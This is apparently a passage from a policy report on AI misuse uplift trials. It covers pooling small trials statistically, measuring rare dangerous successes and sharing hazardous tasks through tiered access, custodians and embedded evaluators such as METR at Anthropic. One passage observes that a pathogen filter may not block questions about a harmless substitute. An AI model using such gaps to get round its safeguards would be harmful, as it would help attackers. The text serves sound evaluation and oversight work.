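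Here τ measures how much the true effects of AI vary between tasks, and s is the standard error of the task's own result. When s equals τ, the estimate moves halfway from that result to the average. A task with few successes has a large s, so its estimate moves most of the way to the average.

The risk ratio for the three central tasks together could rise from 0.79 in the simple count to 1.32 in the model because the count used only the nine people who completed all three, while the model also used the results of people who had succeeded at one or two. Under the model, the probability that AI helped with the three tasks together is 78%.

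The team compared four versions of the model by how well each predicted results it hadn't seen. Allowing for differences in people's skill improved the score greatly, from about −363 to −309. Pooling across tasks improved it only from −310.8 to −309.0, a very small change relative to the uncertainty in these scores. The data therefore give almost no reason to choose between pooling and separate estimates. With five tasks, how far pooling should move the estimates depends largely on what the analyst assumes about τ.

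Pooling results across trials (meta-analysis) could provide enough participants. Just over four trials of Active Site's size would together have about 320 people per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and no single team would have to pay for all of them. Ideally, the trials would all use the same tasks, scoring and model. A repository could supply the tasks and scoring.

The model is harder to keep the same, because developers replace their models within months and each mostly wants to test its own. If four developers test four different models, combining the results shows roughly how much AI helps on average but doesn't make the estimate for any one model much more precise. A reader can still compare two models indirectly, through their control groups, but that comparison required a sixfold difference.

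Trials also need to have some tasks and models in common. If one developer always uses a spreadsheet task and another always uses a database task, no statistical method can separate the effect of the model from that of the task. Using both tasks in both developers' trials would solve this, but a difference between the developers' participants could still be mistaken for a difference between their models unless some trials included both models.

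Analysts would need data on each participant, not just risk ratios, so that they could adjust for skill as Hong and colleagues did. The 2026 guidelines call for such data. Analysts would also need the unpublished trials, because pooling makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove publication bias.

### Averages and rare successes

Even a precise average may be the wrong measure in misuse research. If AI makes no difference to 99 people and enables the hundredth to do something dangerous, the average barely changes. Vaccaro and colleagues contrast average improvement for typical users with the greatest uplift for determined bad actors. Seven of the 16 studies covered in interviews by Paskov and colleagues were at least partly about this worst case. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case uplift.

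The objection is strongest against average scores. A pass rate on a very hard task already counts the rare people who succeed, as Active Site's main outcome did. Its interval was so wide because those successes were rare. A harder task comes closer to measuring what a regulator fears, but it also leaves fewer successes to compare.

If one person in 100 could complete a dangerous project with a certain model, a trial that gave the model to 77 people would have a 54% chance of including at least one such person. It would need 299 people for a 95% chance. Even if none of the 77 succeeded, the true success rate could still be nearly 4%.

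Zhang and colleagues report the average score of the top half of performers alongside the average for everyone. The top-half average gives some idea of what more capable people can do, but it uses only half the sample, and some people are in that half partly because they were lucky. A team could instead measure ability separately and check whether AI helps more capable people more.

Hong and colleagues did this for growing cells, the central task with the most successes. Participants' odds of success nearly doubled with each extra standard deviation in their score on a test of non-verbal reasoning. But the trial was too imprecise to show whether ability changed the effect of AI. The best estimate was that the benefit of AI hardly changed with each extra standard deviation, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of more than half to more than a doubling.

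Recruiting only capable, motivated people would produce more successes from the same number of participants. It would also measure a different kind of uplift, because these people may not need the model for much of what a novice could do only with it.

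## Hazardous tasks, trade secrets and access

The sixth premise is that teams can share tasks despite hazard and secrecy. The comparison with open software repositories is weakest here. By 2014, more than 2,100 people had registered with SIR, the software testing repository, which was a success for a collection of faulty programs. It would be a security failure if that many people held copies of tasks that stand in for steps towards a biological weapon.

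When companies wouldn't share their programs, software researchers could use free software instead, which often does much the same job. Researchers who study weapons have no ready-made substitute, so they have to invent a harmless one or restrict who sees the task.

### Three reasons to withhold a task

A task may teach an attacker something. It may reveal how a company tests or trains its models. Or it may get into models' training data once it is public, which would spoil it as a test. Each reason calls for a different audience and a different amount of detail:

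| Reason for secrecy | Who should not see the task | Who could see it | What the team could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could instruct an attacker | The general public | Researchers whose identity and purpose someone has checked | Field, format, time limit and overall result |
| It reveals a company's methods | Rival developers | Regulators and evaluators who have agreed to keep it secret | Whatever would not help a rival |
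| Models could train on it | Anyone who might put it online or into training data | Outside reviewers | Everything, once the task has retired |

Who should have access to a task depends on the reason for restricting it. A rival developer's biosecurity staff could probably read a hazardous task without adding much to the danger, but a company would be especially reluctant to show them its methods. If the concern is that the task could end up in training data, even the developer whose model is being tested shouldn't have it in advance.

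The reasons for secrecy also last for different lengths of time. Company methods lose their commercial value as rivals catch up, and publishing a test can't spoil its future results once it has been retired. A hazardous task usually stays hazardous, and may become more so as better models help readers act on it.

A repository that marked all such tasks "confidential" would therefore restrict some too much and others too little. The library spreadsheet is harmless and contains no company secrets, so its owners could show it to any number of reviewers as long as nobody posted it online before the trial.

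Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Outsiders who find a gap in a published trial usually can't tell which reason applies.

There is also no agreed way to decide what is hazardous. In February 2026, Pannu, an expert quoted in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), said that no expert-backed guidance existed on which biological data pose meaningful risks. Some developers were therefore guessing which data to leave out of training. Pannu was talking about training data, but a task repository would need similar guidance. Without it, a company could call a task hazardous because the result was embarrassing, and nobody would have an agreed standard for challenging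 that decision.

### What practitioners said about secrecy

Paskov and colleagues report that three of the 16 uplift studies covered in their interviews were likely to stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons, but they don't give a number for each reason. The reason matters because a company could show a regulator a commercially sensitive trial under a secrecy agreement, but a hazardous one would also need secure handling.

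Three in 16 is probably too low an estimate for the field, because people with more secrets to protect had more reason to decline an interview. Paskov and colleagues think disclosure rules, more than lack of interest, explain why only one participant worked at an AI company.

Published studies often leave out important details of their methods on safety grounds, according to Paskov and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models as an example. The expert who complained that such reports don't make clear how long participants had for a task also couldn't tell whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or an intensive planning exercise.

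Hazard is a poor reason to leave out details such as whether a test was multiple choice or lasted a week, because an attacker learns almost nothing from them. A repository could improve reporting with little effort by requiring them even for tasks it never shows to anyone.

Other metadata is more sensitive. If a repository published which steps AI had helped novices with most, attackers would learn when to rely on AI and when to find a human expert. The detailed scores that are most useful for comparing trials may therefore need more protection than the task description.

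The experts offered two remedies. One expert wanted advisory boards of scientists and other specialists to review what a team should publish. The team might consult doctors about a trial of medical tasks, or national security advisers about one on bioterrorism. A developer would then no longer be the only judge of whether its own results were too dangerous to release.

The other remedy is tiered access, in which different readers get different amounts of detail. The public might see a trial's design and overall result, while registered researchers could see the scoring rules and data on individual participants, and a few vetted reviewers could see the task itself. This suits the three reasons for secrecy well because a team can match the audience to the risk. But Paskov and colleagues don't report anyone trying either remedy in an uplift trial.

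Both depend on developers' cooperation. One expert said contracts can guarantee outside researchers the right to publish. Paskov and colleagues add that the chance of getting such a contract depends on how much power each side has. A university team that needs a developer's unreleased model can't easily insist on its own terms.

### Biology tests that several teams can use

Organisations already share some biology tests and materials, although these are for testing models, not people. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers similar skills but focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons.

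*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the Beam model's results on the July 2026 versions of both tests. The virology score covers only the 107 questions without images, and the report warns readers not to treat it as a result for the whole test. If another developer ran all 279 questions and reported a score under the same name, readers could at least see that the two scores were not comparable, because the Beam report gives the test's release date and the number of questions used.

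As a compromise, these tests cover practical knowledge close to the most dangerous content but leave that content out. This is easier to do with a question than with a task for people, since a question can test one piece of knowledge on its own.

For more sensitive material, a custodian can keep a record of who has it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and SecureBio do this for a collection of biology papers that researchers use to test "unlearning", the removal of knowledge from a model. On the request form, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, applicants list their affiliations and every collaborator who may see the papers, and agree not to share them with anyone else without permission. Applicants can send an email if nothing arrives within 24 hours, which suggests that checks are usually quick.

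This solves a problem Pannu raised, that nobody can track who downloads risky data posted anonymously. It would also protect reasonably well against accidental leaks into training data, because most researchers will keep a promise not to post something online. It would do much less to stop a determined attacker, who could lie on the form or steal a collaborator's copy.

SecureBio may be the closest thing to a custodian in biology testing. It has run the same questions on models from several companies and is also one of Anthropic's independent evaluators. But a custodian of uplift tasks would also have to supervise trials or trust the developers who ran them.

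### Letting evaluators into the company

The alternative to moving sensitive material is to bring outsiders to it. In October 2026, Anthropic said it had begun to give METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Sizov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

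Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can require redactions in a few narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is a little generous because METR, unlike a bank examiner, has no legal authority and depends on Anthropic's invitation.

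OpenAI announced its own scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. Staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess parts of OpenAI's work in a secure environment on its premises, under rules about scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

The Transluce project is the most relevant to a task repository. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A reviewer of private uplift tasks would do much the same job, checking whether the tasks measure what the company thinks they measure.

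Researchers told NPR that the scheme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) made the same complaint but praised the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had let them in voluntarily.

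Within three weeks, one of the four, Apollo Research, was in a public dispute with OpenAI. Apollo had planned to have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine several stages of a model's development. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research then complained that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

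Outsiders can't settle who is right. But Apollo had secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, as it says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). An evaluator without that right might have to publish a reassuring result without telling readers how little it had seen. Anyone who reviews private uplift tasks would need the same right, because readers need to know whether the reviewer saw all the tasks or, say, only three that the developer picked.

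### What readers could check in METR's assessment

METR's work at Anthropic has produced one major report, which gives an idea of how much the public can learn through a trusted intermediary. The report is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research and doesn't include an uplift trial, but readers face a similar problem with the evidence.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks. The assessors interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times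 and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader power than under the terms it announced in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. The redactions therefore mainly protected trade secrets. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

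| What readers can see | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|
| An estimate of 1.9 times from benchmark scores, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods | Estimates of progress in algorithms, and other key measures |
| METR's opinion that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% | How strongly the hidden evidence supports that opinion |
| The kinds of evidence Anthropic redacted | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |
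| That Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety | How it divides that computing power |
| That one METR team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic | Whether this affected the team member's work, which a colleague reviewed |

METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This is a serious limitation, since a second group of experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same data. Even if METR was honest and careful, readers can't rule this out by studying its reasoning more closely.

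An intermediary works better for reporting simple facts than for making judgements. If METR reported that five of 76 people in a control group had finished a hidden task, readers would mostly need to trust that METR had counted correctly and that someone had scored the work properly. Judging whether the hidden task resembles a real attack takes more than a single custodian.

Private access can still reveal what a public summary conceals. METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one important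 indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The public statement was consistent with that estimate but gave readers the wrong impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer could describe an uplift result in the same way, by reporting that uplift was below its limit when the best estimate was only just below it. Someone with access to the full result could point this out.

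This kind of access depends on what the company will allow. In November, a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the information. With hidden uplift tasks, elected representatives might also have a lower tier of access than evaluators chosen by the company.

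Evaluators also have reasons to be cautious. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies influenced the project's design. For example, it offered companies a "silent exit option" and removed some interesting supporting details without marking each removal. These may have been sensible compromises to get several companies to take part. In a repository of uplift trials, however, a silent exit would let a developer withdraw after a bad result, making the remaining results look better than they should.

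### Harmless proxies or a trusted custodian

A harmless proxy task avoids most of these difficulties. Any team can run it, and any reader can check it for mistakes, as several groups eventually did with NASA's software tables. If only a custodian and a few reviewers can see a task, nobody else can find its mistakes.

This makes the tasks less realistic. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study worried that the practice environment might not be enough like the real world, and said that in that case, "who cares about the uplift". Cybersecurity is one of the easier fields for creating realistic tasks, because researchers can build a private network and let people attack it. In biology, a realistic task could itself be dangerous.

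How realistic a task needs to be depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a harmless laboratory task has a success rate of 20% without AI, 40% with model A and 50% with model B. If the dangerous activity is harder but requires the same skills, model B probably helps more with it too. The harmless task could therefore help a regulator rank the two models, but not judge whether either makes a real attack likely, because nobody knows how far the success rates would fall on the dangerous activity.

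Even the ranking of models on a harmless proxy task could be wrong, because a filter that blocks requests about dangerous pathogens may not block questions about a harmless substitute. If model B has a strong filter and model A a weak one, model B could be more helpful on the proxy task but less useful to an attacker. A harmless proxy mainly measures what the underlying models can do. To compare the products people use, someone would have to test the filters separately with more realistic requests.

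A custodian could keep more realistic tasks and let a few experts study them. The experts could also compare each public proxy with the activity it represents and publish their opinion of how good a substitute it is. Using both kinds of task seems better than relying entirely on either. The public would still have an opinion instead of a measurement, and the arrangement would work only if the experts included some who were likely to disagree.

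A custodian cannot hide a task from the participants in a human trial, and Amazon's trial of attack planning had 527 of them. The custodian could admit only people who had passed a security check, but they would no longer resemble the novices the trial is supposed to represent. The most realistic hazardous tasks are therefore unsuitable for a large novice trial, however well the custodian guards its files.

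### A central store as a target

A custodian also creates a new danger, because a single break-in at the central store could expose every developer's tasks, not just one developer's.

Suppose that ten developers each have one set of hazardous tasks. Any organisation that holds tasks has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, and the break-ins are independent:

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one set leaks | Chance that all ten leak |
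|---|---|---|
| Each developer holds only its own set | 18% | Almost zero |
| A custodian holds the only copies | 2% | 2% |
| Each developer keeps its own set and the custodian has copies of all ten | 20% | 2% |
| The custodian and every developer hold all ten sets | 20% | 20% |

A single well-guarded store is safest if one leaked set would do most of the damage, but keeping the sets with separate developers is safer if the damage comes mainly from having them all together. The real odds would be less favourable to the custodian, because a larger collection attracts more capable thieves. But even if the custodian's chance of a break-in were 10%, the chance of at least one leak would be lower than with ten separate stores.

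The worst way to share hazardous tasks is to let every user download a full copy, as an open software repository does. A custodian would do better to have approved teams work on its premises, as OpenAI's assessors work at OpenAI.

The trial records in a repository may be more dangerous than the tasks. A trial of attack planning, for example, produces hundreds of plans and expert judgements of which ones might work. Rodriguez and colleagues could correct the coding of Active Site's laboratory trial only because they had the participants' notebooks. In a misuse trial, the records needed for a similar correction are the ones an attacker would most want, so a custodian might reasonably want to destroy them.

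METR describes some of the usual precautions in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits what any one careless or dishonest employee can reveal, but it also means fewer colleagues can notice a mistake.
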